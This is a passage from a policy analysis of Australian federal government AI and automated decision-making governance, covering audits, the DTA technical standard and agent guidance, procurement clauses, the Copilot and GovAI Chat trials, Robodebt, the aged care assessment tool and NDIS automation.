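### The audit of the health department

The ANAO's newest audit, published on 21 September 2026, gives the most detail on what happens when nobody checks a system before launch. The health department had built six models to find fraud and serious errors in claims on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It considered one of them to be AI and used that model from July 2024 to December 2025.

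The ANAO found that the department had made no considered assessment of ethical or legal risks, privacy, cyber security or the suitability of the data before developing and deploying the system. The department's testing, approval and monitoring also had weaknesses. For more than a year, the AI model operated under the DTA's first policy, which did not require such assessments.

The model helped identify eight potential cases of fraud or non-compliance, worth an estimated A$5.2 million, and early analysis suggested that it worked. The department stopped using it because staff could not keep up with the manual checks its alerts required, but did not assess the costs and benefits of stopping. A risk assessment might have missed this problem, since it concerned workload more than harm.

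In April 2026, the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners told the auditors that it could not see how the department was using AI to check claims (RACGP, *Submission to the ANAO*, 2026). The college wanted transparent reporting and preferred the department to avoid such tools where possible. That preference is unsurprising, since the college represents doctors whose claims the tools could flag, but its complaint about the lack of visibility is fair.

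The department has since set up a process for registering and assessing its uses of AI. In its own stocktake in June 2026, it still found some unapproved use, and the auditors recommended controls to make sure staff follow the approval process.

### Parliament's warning and the missing reply

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines how federal bodies spend money and perform, held an inquiry into public sector AI to find out whether the government's policies were fit for purpose. It published its report, *Proceed with caution*, in early 2025.

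The inquiry heard that the DTA and the industry department were leading the government's AI policy, according to *Policy and regulatory environment*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's report. Committee chair Linda Burney argued that the rules must allow for both the promise of AI and its "inherent and significant risks", according to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025). GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use* reported her warning that if the government did not put coordinated rules in place now, AI could soon outpace its ability to do so.

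The report's four recommendations called for data on how public servants use and understand AI, a whole-of-government working group, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and emerging technologies, and guidance from the DTA. The ANAO noted that the government had not responded by June 2026, more than a year after the report. By then the government had responded to a separate Senate inquiry into AI, which reported in November 2024.

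Although the government did not reply to the report, it later introduced version 2.0 of the policy, the registers and the AI Review Committee, which address some of the parliamentary committee's concerns. But a formal response would have required ministers to accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. The government's delay in answering a committee of Parliament is not a good sign for non-binding advice.

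### Review before launch or audit afterwards?

Central review before launch makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo. If a family has lost its home because a model put its claim at the bottom of a list, a critical audit two years later is little help. Changes are also cheaper at the design stage, before an agency has signed a long contract or retrained its staff. A group that sees proposals from many agencies can recognise an error that each would otherwise make separately. A small commission with no AI specialist also gets the Privacy Commissioner's opinion without hiring anyone.

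Relying on ANAO audits can mean that checks come late. IP Australia had been using AI for eight years before the ANAO reported on it, and the health department had abandoned its model nine months before the auditors published their findings. The ANAO produced three of these reports in 19 months. At about two a year, it would need roughly half a century to audit all 106 non-corporate entities, although it can sensibly start with those that use AI most.

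Still, there are serious reasons to leave decisions with agencies and check them later. An agency knows its own law, staff and clients better than a committee that meets every six weeks. If a committee could veto projects, officials might treat its approval as proof of safety, and after a failure the agency and the committee could each blame the other. Similarly, Poole stressed that the committee was not there to replace agencies' accountability.

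Auditors can also find problems that nobody could find in a proposal. The ATO's failure to monitor its models and the backlog of alerts that the health department could not clear became visible only once the models were running. A supplier can change a model after the committee has read the assessment, but an auditor can compare what the agency promised with what it did. The auditor also publishes the results, while the committee's advice goes to the agency.

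Advance review seems worth the delay for systems that could seriously harm individuals, and later audit is enough for most others. The federal arrangements come fairly close to this on paper, but whether a system gets reviewed depends on the agency's own rating of it. The health department's model illustrates this weakness, because a department that has not assessed a system has no residual rating to trigger a referral.

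The DTA could reduce this weakness without a new law. Every six months it could draw a random sample of perhaps 50 uses from the registers, ask for the full assessments and have officials from other agencies rate them again without seeing the original ratings. If the new ratings were usually higher, the DTA would know that agencies were underrating their risks, and could send the worst cases to the committee. Sampling would not find systems that an agency had left off its register, such as the six commercial tools missing from IP Australia's inventory. The DTA could look for those by comparing registers with agencies' software licences, or the auditors could keep looking for them one agency at a time.

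## Building, buying and using AI systems

An agency can assess a system carefully and still build it badly, buy it on poor terms or let staff feed it the wrong information. To help, the DTA has issued a technical standard, contract clauses and guidance on buying AI, and the Department of Finance is developing a chat assistant for the whole public service. Nearly all of this is optional for agencies. The main exception is the Department of Home Affairs' security rules.

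### The technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers three phases of an AI system's life: discover, operate and retire. It divides these into eight stages and adds practices for the whole life cycle. The standard has 42 statements of what agencies need to do. These statements contain 148 criteria, of which the DTA labels 90 "required" and 58 "recommended".

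| Stage | Phase | Typical subjects | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life cycle | All | Audit trails, bias, version control | 14 | 12 |
| Design | Discover | The problem, alternatives without AI, possible harms | 13 | 4 |
| Data | Discover | Quality, and how well the data represents people | 9 | 18 |
| Train | Discover | Choosing, building and tuning a model | 15 | 5 |
| Evaluate | Discover | Testing | 15 | 4 |
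| Integrate | Operate | Connecting the system to the agency's own systems | 0 | 3 |
| Deploy | Operate | Phased launch, plans for disruption | 3 | 8 |
| Monitor | Operate | Performance, safety, cost, incidents | 14 | 4 |
| Decommission | Retire | Shutting down, keeping records | 7 | 0 |

The standard requires agencies to watermark AI-generated media, but it only recommends "red teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also only recommends having a way to return to the last stable version after a failure. For a public chatbot, both measures seem more important than a watermark, although the required tests for harmful inputs and known vulnerabilities partly overlap with red teaming.

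How much of the standard applies depends on who built the system. An agency that builds its own model has to deal with every stage. With a product such as Copilot, which a supplier largely builds and runs, the agency still handles design, monitoring and retirement, but the other five stages apply conditionally. For those stages, the agency may need to get the supplier's agreement or test rigorously to make up for what it cannot see. An agency that fine-tunes a bought model, by training it further for a particular purpose, takes over the supplier's responsibility for applying the standard.

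### Why an optional standard has requirements

The "required" criteria are those an agency must satisfy to meet the standard. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* to the standard, they derive from Australian legislation, regulation and policies, and from ethics principles. Agencies that don't use the standard therefore still have many of the underlying duties, such as protecting personal information, keeping records and obeying anti-discrimination law. An agency can more easily skip a requirement that no statute backs, and testing whether staff can take control of a system is probably one of these.

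When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the standard on 31 July 2025, it only encouraged agencies to begin applying it. Less than five months later, version 2.0 of the AI policy strongly recommended that they do so. There is a reasonable case for keeping the standard voluntary, because meeting 90 requirements would be a lot of work for a tool that sorts internal mail. That case is weaker for systems that can seriously harm people, so the DTA could make the required criteria compulsory for uses with a high inherent risk, which agencies already have to identify.

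### Testing, monitoring and retirement

For the hypothetical system that ranks hardship claims by urgency, the criteria would require the agency to keep training data separate from test data, because a model usually scores better on examples it has already seen. The agency would also have to test the system with incorrect and harmful inputs, under extreme conditions and with a diverse group of users.

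A system that ranks claims is hard to test because nobody knows the correct position of each claim. The standard suggests metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input and check that the output responds as it should. If they rewrite a claim in simpler English without altering the facts, its place in the list should stay the same. If they bring the claimant's eviction date forward by a month, the claim should move up the list. A few hundred pairs like these could reveal bias against people who write poorly before the system affects anyone.

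Monitoring covers matters such as errors, cost, security and drift, as well as whether human oversight is working. The DTA suggests that interviews and watching staff use the system may reveal more than a cheap survey. It also advises agencies to look for missing data, for example by checking whether some groups are not using the system. This is good advice because people who give up on a service seldom complain about it.

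To retire a system, an agency must work out the effects of losing it, tell the people affected, preserve its compliance records and wipe or reassign the computing resources. The health department dropped its Medicare model without weighing the costs and benefits. The standard already called for an impact analysis at the time, but the department was not required to follow the standard.

### The addendum on AI agents

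On 4 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added guidance on AI agents, which fills part of the gap in the December 2025 assessment guidance.

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* to the addendum, agencies should build decision points and approvals into an AI agent's work, limit what it keeps in memory and control the tools it can use. They should also have a kill switch and a way to restore the last safe state. When they retire an agent, they need to shut it down securely, because an abandoned agent may still have access to other systems.

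The addendum gives "human-on-the-loop" oversight as an example, in which the agent runs by itself while a person watches and intervenes when needed. This suits work that staff can easily reverse. An agent that sends letters to claimants could send hundreds before anyone read its logs, so it would need approval in advance. The addendum includes both methods, and the agency has to choose between them.

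The addendum extends a standard that agencies do not have to use. The form for the compulsory assessment of an agent dates from December 2025, before the addendum, so an official could complete it without knowing that the addendum existed. Adding a question about permissions and approvals would be an easy way to link the form to the addendum.

### What goes into a contract

Most agencies will buy AI more often than they build it, so the contract has to secure much of what the technical standard sets out. The DTA published version 2.0 of its model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The clauses cover purchases of AI systems and also services in which the seller may use AI, which Mallesons' *The DTA’s Model AI Clauses* lists separately. The government's lawyers considered the European Union's AI Act and model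 clauses while drafting the DTA's clauses, and AGS's *Legal update no327* advises buyers to tailor the text to each contract.

Later in 2025 the DTA turned the clauses into a full contract for AI that a supplier provides through the cloud. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* contains one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products, which the buyer refines and monitors, and another for cases where the seller also configures the product or builds a new one. Both sets deal with:

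- information about the underlying AI model and its training data;
- notice of incidents;
- a "circuit breaker" for intervening in the system or disengaging it;
- fairness, human oversight and explanations;
- logs of what the system does;
- the return of the agency's data and the destruction of AI datasets.

How much a supplier has to reveal depends on which clauses the buyer keeps from the DTA's contract template. The detailed testing clause and the clause on auditing the supplier's AI records are both optional, so an official could delete them and still have a contract based on the template. A useful term that is not optional says that if a supplier makes staff click "I agree" to extra conditions, those conditions have no effect.

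The clauses offer two arrangements for intellectual property, according to the law firm DDG. Either the agency owns the contract material, or the supplier keeps ownership and grants a broad, irrevocable licence. In both cases the agency can use, adapt and disclose the system, which should make it easier to show an auditor how it works.

Suppliers may resist some of this. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), another law firm, called the clauses "quite buyer friendly" and noted that they do little about the buyer's role in training a system and supplying its data. The objection is fair, since a supplier cannot guarantee good rankings from an agency's incomplete records. The clauses also favour small buyers less in practice, because a small commission that needs fifty licences for a global company's standard product has little power to change that company's terms.

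The DTA's December 2025 guidance on buying AI adds step-by-step advice on finding and managing the risks. The agency has also explored using AI to score the case studies that suppliers submit in its own tenders. techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reports that if the scores differ significantly, or the case study is rated unacceptable, a second human evaluator reviews it and the AI's score no longer counts. This protects suppliers against an odd result from the model, but it would not reveal an error that the first evaluator and the model shared.

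### When the supplier changes the model

The contract template has an optional clause on "iterations" of an AI system, but it appears only in the set of clauses for configured or purpose-built systems. A buyer of an off-the-shelf product has to rely on the general maintenance terms, which include a clause on continuous modifications, and on any terms it adds itself. According to DDG, a buyer may also require regular reports on system updates.

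Under the technical standard, agencies should understand before launch what automatic updates could do and whether the updates can be turned off. The standard recommends testing again after a change to catch new defects. One method is to run the old and new versions on the same historical data and compare their results, including accuracy and fairness. An agency can do this only if it has kept such data and can stay on the old version until it finishes the comparison.

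### The Deloitte report

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte apologised and partly refunded the government after AI-generated errors were found in its report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* mentioned the case in its coverage of the APS AI Plan that November. The plan included a promise of additional model clauses. Katy Gallagher said the clauses were about transparency and that consultants and contractors would have to follow central guidance on AI.

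The timing suggests the case at least made the promise more urgent, though the article does not say one caused the other. The law firm Maddocks expected the new clauses to supplement the DTA's existing ones. *New Australian Public Service AI Plan* (2025), from the newsletter Real Safety, describes changes to the Commonwealth Contracting Suite, the government's standard set of contract documents, as also still to come after the plan's release.

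The DTA's March 2025 clauses covered sellers who use AI to deliver a service, so agencies could already set terms for consultants before the errors became public. Stricter clauses will help only where agencies put them into contracts. Even when a consultant discloses that it used AI, the department still has to have someone check the footnotes for false references.

### The Copilot trial of 2024

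The government's best-known test of generative AI at work was a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the DTA coordinated across the public service from 1 January to 30 June 2024. Accounts of its size differ. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* gives 5,765 licences, and The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* gives 56 agencies, while GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024) gives more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies.

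The evaluation relied mostly on what participants said. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Approach and methodology*, 1,556 people answered a survey before they used Copilot and 1,159 answered the next survey. The DTA and the consultancy Nous Group also held 32 interviews and 17 focus groups, and the evaluators drew on six agencies' internal studies.

According to FST Media's *Govt reports on efficiency gains post Microsoft Copilot trial*, 77 per cent of participants were satisfied with Copilot and 86 per cent hoped to keep using it. Some 69 per cent noticed that they finished tasks faster, and 61 per cent thought their work had improved. The most quoted result was a saving of up to an hour a day.

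Users estimated that hour themselves, and people can easily overestimate the time a new tool saves, especially if they forget the minutes spent correcting its drafts. The second survey had about one respondent for every five of the 5,765 licences, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. Some questions drew only a few hundred answers. Two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less, so even if it did save an hour on some tasks, that would not mean an hour saved every day.

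A much smaller saving could have covered the cost of the trial. It cost more than A$1.2 million, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*, or roughly A$160 to A$210 a person, depending on which count of participants is right. If an hour of an official's time costs A$60, saving three or four hours over six months would cover that. This calculation may leave out the time agencies spent on training and support, and it assumes that the work was as good as before. Timing similar tasks with and without Copilot, and having someone mark the results without knowing which was which, could have tested both speed and quality.

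In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, participants raised concerns that saving time would not resolve. They worried about bias that nobody had yet identified, growing dependence on one vendor, and the possibility that they and their colleagues would "lack deep knowledge of topics". The last is a particular problem for a public service, which needs people who can tell when a fluent draft is wrong.

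### GovAI and GovAI Chat

The Department of Finance runs GovAI, a shared platform through which the government aims to avoid dependence on one vendor. Mallesons' *Australian Government gets AI ready* reports that GovAI opened to agencies on the day the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released the technical standard. The DTA's *The Vision*, a page of the APS AI Plan, says GovAI provides central AI tools and prevents vendor lock-in by brokering models.

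The plan promises generative AI for every public servant through GovAI Chat. In November 2025, AAP's *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* reported that GovAI Chat would arrive by the end of 2026 and described it as trained on government data. The Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open* instead describes it as offering leading commercial models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, inside one government environment.

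GovAI Chat is still best understood as a trial. According to GovAI, the alpha was due in April 2026, with places for up to 5,000 APS employees. Even if every place was filled, it would have reached only about one in 40 of the roughly 200,000 people in the APS. The beta, scheduled for 27 July 2026, was to add newer models and improve web search and the handling of long documents, while remaining free. Giving everyone access by the end of December would require a very large expansion from the alpha.

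Small agencies have the most to gain from GovAI Chat. A commission with a few dozen staff may not be able to negotiate its own AI contract or vet several models, and GovAI Chat would give it access to vetted models without a contract or purchase of its own. The plan also includes a central register of generative AI assessments, so that agencies can avoid duplicating work. Shared assessments should save time on questions about the product, such as where it stores data, but each agency still has to consider its own uses.

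The plan gives more money to adoption than to oversight. Department of Finance papers show that, over four years, its central team gets A$28.9 million to speed up the use of safe and effective AI, while the DTA gets A$7.7 million to strengthen AI governance and set up the AI Review Committee. A further A$22.1 million goes to the DTA and the Australian Public Service Commission for staff skills and workforce planning. Rolling out a tool costs more than writing rules for it, but A$7.7 million is less than A$2 million a year for an agency whose workload is growing as its staff shrinks.

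### Which tool for which information

Whether staff may enter information into an AI tool depends first on how sensitive it is. Federal agencies mark most routine business OFFICIAL. Material that could do limited damage if it leaked is marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and the higher levels are PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

Finance's 2026 instructions for GovAI Chat apply this scheme by limiting the app to publicly available and OFFICIAL information, according to GovAI. An official could use it to summarise a published report or tidy an ordinary internal email. A hardship claim containing someone's medical history would normally be too sensitive, even though the government manages the app. The agency would need to use a system it had authorised for more sensitive material.

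Under the APS AI Plan, the DTA and Home Affairs are to lead work on guidance for using public AI tools with information up to OFFICIAL, the same limit that applies to GovAI Chat. The advantage of GovAI Chat is therefore that it provides a more controlled place to use the same information, not that it opens up a new class of information to AI. The government also intends the tool's responses to be auditable.

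The DTA's advice on public AI tools is optional, but non-corporate Commonwealth entities must follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, which is run by the Department of Home Affairs. In February 2025 Home Affairs used the framework to issue Direction 001-2025, which banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. The DTA's contract template applies a similar ban to suppliers through a clause against "Banned AI Systems". In the template, the DTA also refers buyers to a Home Affairs advisory on using OFFICIAL information with generative AI, and asks them to add any contract terms they need to comply with it.

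Security classification rules protect information, but they do less to protect the people affected by an AI system's use. For example, the rules allow an official to ask GovAI Chat whether a small company's grant application meets the published criteria, if the application contains nothing above OFFICIAL. But if the answer materially influences the decision, the use is in scope of the DTA's policy and the agency must assess it.

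## Automated decisions and the limits of the policy

An agency can complete the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) assessment, adopt every safeguard in it and still lack the legal power to let a computer make a decision. Usually only Parliament can give it that power. In its guidance for officials, the DTA warns agencies not to treat the assessment as legal advice or as authorisation for a proposed use of AI.

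### Who has the power to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system, with or without AI, to make or largely determine an official decision. *Chapter 5* of an Australian Parliament report on AI uses a wider definition, which also covers systems that recommend a decision, guide an official through the law or find some of the facts.

Acts normally give the power to make a decision to a particular person, such as a minister, a departmental secretary or an official acting for one of them, rather than to a computer. In 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision to reduce a taxpayer's interest charges, and so did not bind the tax office, because no official had actually concluded that the charges should be reduced.

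The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that they need express legislative authority if a system itself will make an administrative decision under legislation. A 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, counted 46 instances of primary legislation with such authority. A typical provision lets the head of an agency arrange for a computer to decide and treats the result as the agency head's own decision, so that someone is still legally responsible.

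An automated system with the authority to make a decision must also comply with administrative law, the rules on how officials use their powers, which require decisions to be legal, fair and rational. Compliance is easiest when the decision involves no judgement. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give the example of a benefit that depends only on whether a person's name is in a citizenship database, something a computer can check at least as well as an official can.

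Other decisions are evaluative. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) gives the examples of deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a "fit and proper person". The law requires the agency to consider each case on its merits, and a program that applies a fixed rule to such questions may prevent this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns departments that Senate committees will look for this problem in their bills.

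People who think a decision is wrong can often ask the agency to review it, then go to a tribunal that can make a new decision. They can also ask a court to rule on whether the decision was lawful. The DTA's policy gives them none of these rights, and a breach of it does not by itself make a decision unlawful. If the agency with the hypothetical hardship system skipped its impact assessment, a claimant would still have to show that something was wrong with the decision on the claim.

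A lawful system can also become unlawful when the law changes. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their payments. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found cancellations under one section of social security law were not lawful. The system had cancelled payments automatically without considering job seekers' circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025). The Ombudsman's report title included the phrase "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't". The DTA's rule on rechecking an AI use after a material change might not catch this, because the law can change while the use stays the same.

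### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare payments with tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When people did not supply fortnightly details, the scheme spread the total evenly across the period and treated the average as their actual income.

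Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
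| Benefit she received | A$600 | None |
| Benefit due on her actual income | A$600 | None |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$150 | She made no claim |

Averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$450 in each of the first 13 fortnights, so the government would demand A$5,850 that she did not owe.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but it fails for casual workers and people who move in and out of work, who are the people likely to claim benefits for part of a year. The main defect was that the government treated an average as proof of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, which it was not, and no law allowed the government to treat it that way. The use of a computer was not the main defect, because social security law already let the departmental secretary use computers to make decisions.

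In 2021, when Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of the Robodebt class action, he said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. Officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but automation let the government apply it to far more people with far fewer human checks.

### Would the AI policy have covered Robodebt?

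Robodebt probably would not count as AI under the OECD definition that the Digital Transformation Agency uses, which requires a system to infer how to generate its output. Robodebt did infer fortnightly income from an annual total, in the everyday sense of the word, but it did so by simple division, using a formula people had chosen in advance. A model trained on past cases would meet the definition because it derives its method from those cases.

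The definition of AI is loose enough for someone to argue that Robodebt met it. If Robodebt had counted as AI, it would easily have been in scope, because it used personal data and shaped administrative decisions. Its owner would have had to assess its fairness and record what legal advice the agency had obtained.

Even then, the assessment might not have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. An official determined to launch it could have written "legal advice obtained" on the form without revealing what the advice was. An approving officer who asked to read the advice could have changed the outcome.

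The gap matters because conventional software can do as much damage as AI. An agency could spend months assessing a language model that drafts letters without assessing a spreadsheet formula that cuts people's payments. The policy lists a guide on automated decision-making among its related frameworks, but agencies can comply with the policy without following the guide.

### The framework that has not arrived

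The royal commission on Robodebt made two recommendations on automation in July 2023. The first was that the government consider legislating a consistent framework for automation. The commission said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, agencies should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

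The government agreed to consider a framework, Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*, and accepted that it should improve transparency and offer clear paths to review. It also committed to "considering" the oversight body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The commission's cautious wording made this easy, because a government can consider an idea indefinitely without rejecting it.

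The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would lead development of a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews reported that this was one of five AI safety priorities. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that industry minister Tim Ayres promised transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service.

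The July announcement left open the most important question, which is whether an Act would back the code. Without one, the code would have much the same weakness as the DTA's policy, because it would instruct officials but give the people affected no new right to enforce those instructions. It could still be useful if it covered every automated decision, including those that involve no AI.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September to create a mandatory legal framework for automated decisions, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Such bills seldom pass without government support. By 4 December 2026, almost three and a half years after the royal commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions.

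### The aged care tool that assessors could not override

The Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The tool became mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not replace its results with their own judgement.

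Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis from April 2026, describes eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, they can lose between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The government removed the power to override the algorithm, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results for thousands of people.

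Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two people with the same needs should not receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor, but a tool can be consistent and still be wrong. According to the same analysis, experts had scored the answers by estimating how much support each person would need, and there was no public evidence that anyone had tested the scores against the care people turned out to need.

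By March 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. This figure measures complaints, not how often the tool was wrong. It may also understate dissatisfaction, because people often did not know how the tool had scored them and so had little basis for a challenge.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had implemented the system unreasonably and "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. His ten recommendations included changing the law so assessors could override the algorithm.

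UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, adds that Anderson found no meaningful public explanation of how the tool turned answers into results. He also found that the government had not properly consulted on the current model and that the department had not implemented the royal commission's recommendations on transparency. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department had published some of the scoring rules on 6 October, but that Anderson thought it was not yet clear whether they were detailed enough for independent scrutiny.

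His investigation found enough weaknesses to justify an independent clinical evaluation. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, or show that most people received too little.

The tool has not changed much yet:

- The Senate passed a private member's bill under which the tool would have to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it. In July it had still not passed the House of Representatives.
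- The government has promised an independent review of the assessments, with results in the first half of 2027.
- A new way to review decisions in exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson doubted that a route through the department would be enough.
- In late November a Senate committee again called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This suggests that the earlier bill had still not become law.

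The DTA's policy has played little visible part in this dispute. It binds the health department, but the tool uses scores that experts set in advance, so it may not count as AI. If it does, the department has until 30 April 2027, about 17 months after the tool became mandatory, to check whether an existing system like this one is in scope.

### Automated judgements in disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The government's 2026 bill to change the scheme allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and her colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly let a computer exercise discretion.

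The government presented the power more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes computers doing "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". Few people would object to automating those tasks, but the bill's wording covered much more. It would let a computer decide whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", a central test in the scheme that requires judgement, although the agency need not use the power for that test.

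Brennan and colleagues also objected that the minister could extend automation to further provisions by legislative instrument, without a new Act. They argued that the bill limited people's rights to internal and external review of some automated decisions. They accepted that automation could make the scheme faster and better, but wanted discretion to stay with humans unless the computer was using it for the clear benefit of the person affected. Under this sensible rule, a computer could approve a straightforward request at once and send every possible refusal to an official.

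On 1 July the House of Representatives agreed to an amendment requiring the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week leaves people hardly any time to get a system changed after reading about it. The House also added an independent review in 2029, which must examine the effect on people's rights of review and appeal.

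The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August 2026, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a critical article on the independent news site Michael West. The House agreed the next day, and the Governor-General signed the bill on 20 August (NDIS, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no Senate amendment to the automation powers, so they probably became law in much the same form as the House had passed them.

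The Senate added some protection against a repeat of Robodebt. The agency must tell people that they have a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. These steps would have helped many Robodebt victims if someone at the agency had read their responses.

Weisenberger compares the new disability law with Robodebt, which raised debts without a lawful basis. The disability law creates almost the opposite legal problem because it gives computers express authority, perhaps too much. A person harmed by an automated judgement may therefore find it harder to argue that the judgement lacked legal authority.

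The DTA's policy offers little protection here because it does not bind the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme. The agency is a corporate Commonwealth entity, so it falls outside the policy however advanced the AI it uses.

### Most agencies do not disclose automation

People are unlikely to challenge a computer's role in a decision if they don't know that a computer made it. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. The study covered what they disclosed on their websites under the Information Publication Scheme, which requires agencies to publish certain information about their work.

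| What the agency disclosed | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it used automated decision-making | 4 |
| A reference to automated decision-making, without confirming its use | 9 |
| Neither | 10 |

iTnews reported that the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation did not make clear how they used it, and that none of the 23 agencies published its policies or guidelines on automation. The other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can have legal authority to automate decisions without using it. But the public could not tell which of them used automation, and a one-line statement from each would have made this clear.

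The commissioner's office recommended that agencies disclose their authority to automate, the types of automation they use, the decisions involved and any principles that guide them. The AI transparency statements that the DTA requires do not guarantee this disclosure, because agencies can omit automated systems that do not use AI.

Amendments to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 are due to require agencies and many businesses, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information in decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers computer programs in general, so it would apply to a simple calculation like Robodebt's. However, it requires disclosure only in general terms, and a person refused a payment would still need the reasons for that refusal.

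### Should Parliament write the rules?

An Act's main advantage is that it can give rights to the people affected. The DTA can tell an agency to plan for appeals but cannot create a right to go to a tribunal. An Act can also bind corporate entities and cover simple software. Brennan and colleagues argue that a general law would replace the ad hoc provisions in many Acts with standard safeguards, and would make agencies consider whether a system is lawful before building it.

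Policy is easier to change than legislation. The DTA added its guidance on AI agents less than six months after version 2.0 took effect, whereas Australia still has no general law on automated decisions years after the royal commission. Agencies also automate very different things, and rules strict enough for disability funding would be excessive for a system that renews routine permits. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), the Australian Information Industry Association argues that automation could make public services much more efficient and accurate, though it accepts that poor management can undermine public trust.

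The aged care tool shows that legislation is not enough. The formal rules behind it were part of the problem because they prevented assessors from correcting mistakes. If the tool's results had only been guidance, a memo from the department could have restored assessors' ability to override them.

It would be best to put people's rights in a short Act and leave technical methods to policy. The Act could require every agency to tell people when a computer has made or largely determined a significant decision, give them reasons they can use, and let them ask for a human with the power to change the decision. An agency that finds an error should also have to look for everyone else affected. The DTA could then keep updating its advice on testing, monitoring and new kinds of AI without asking Parliament each time.

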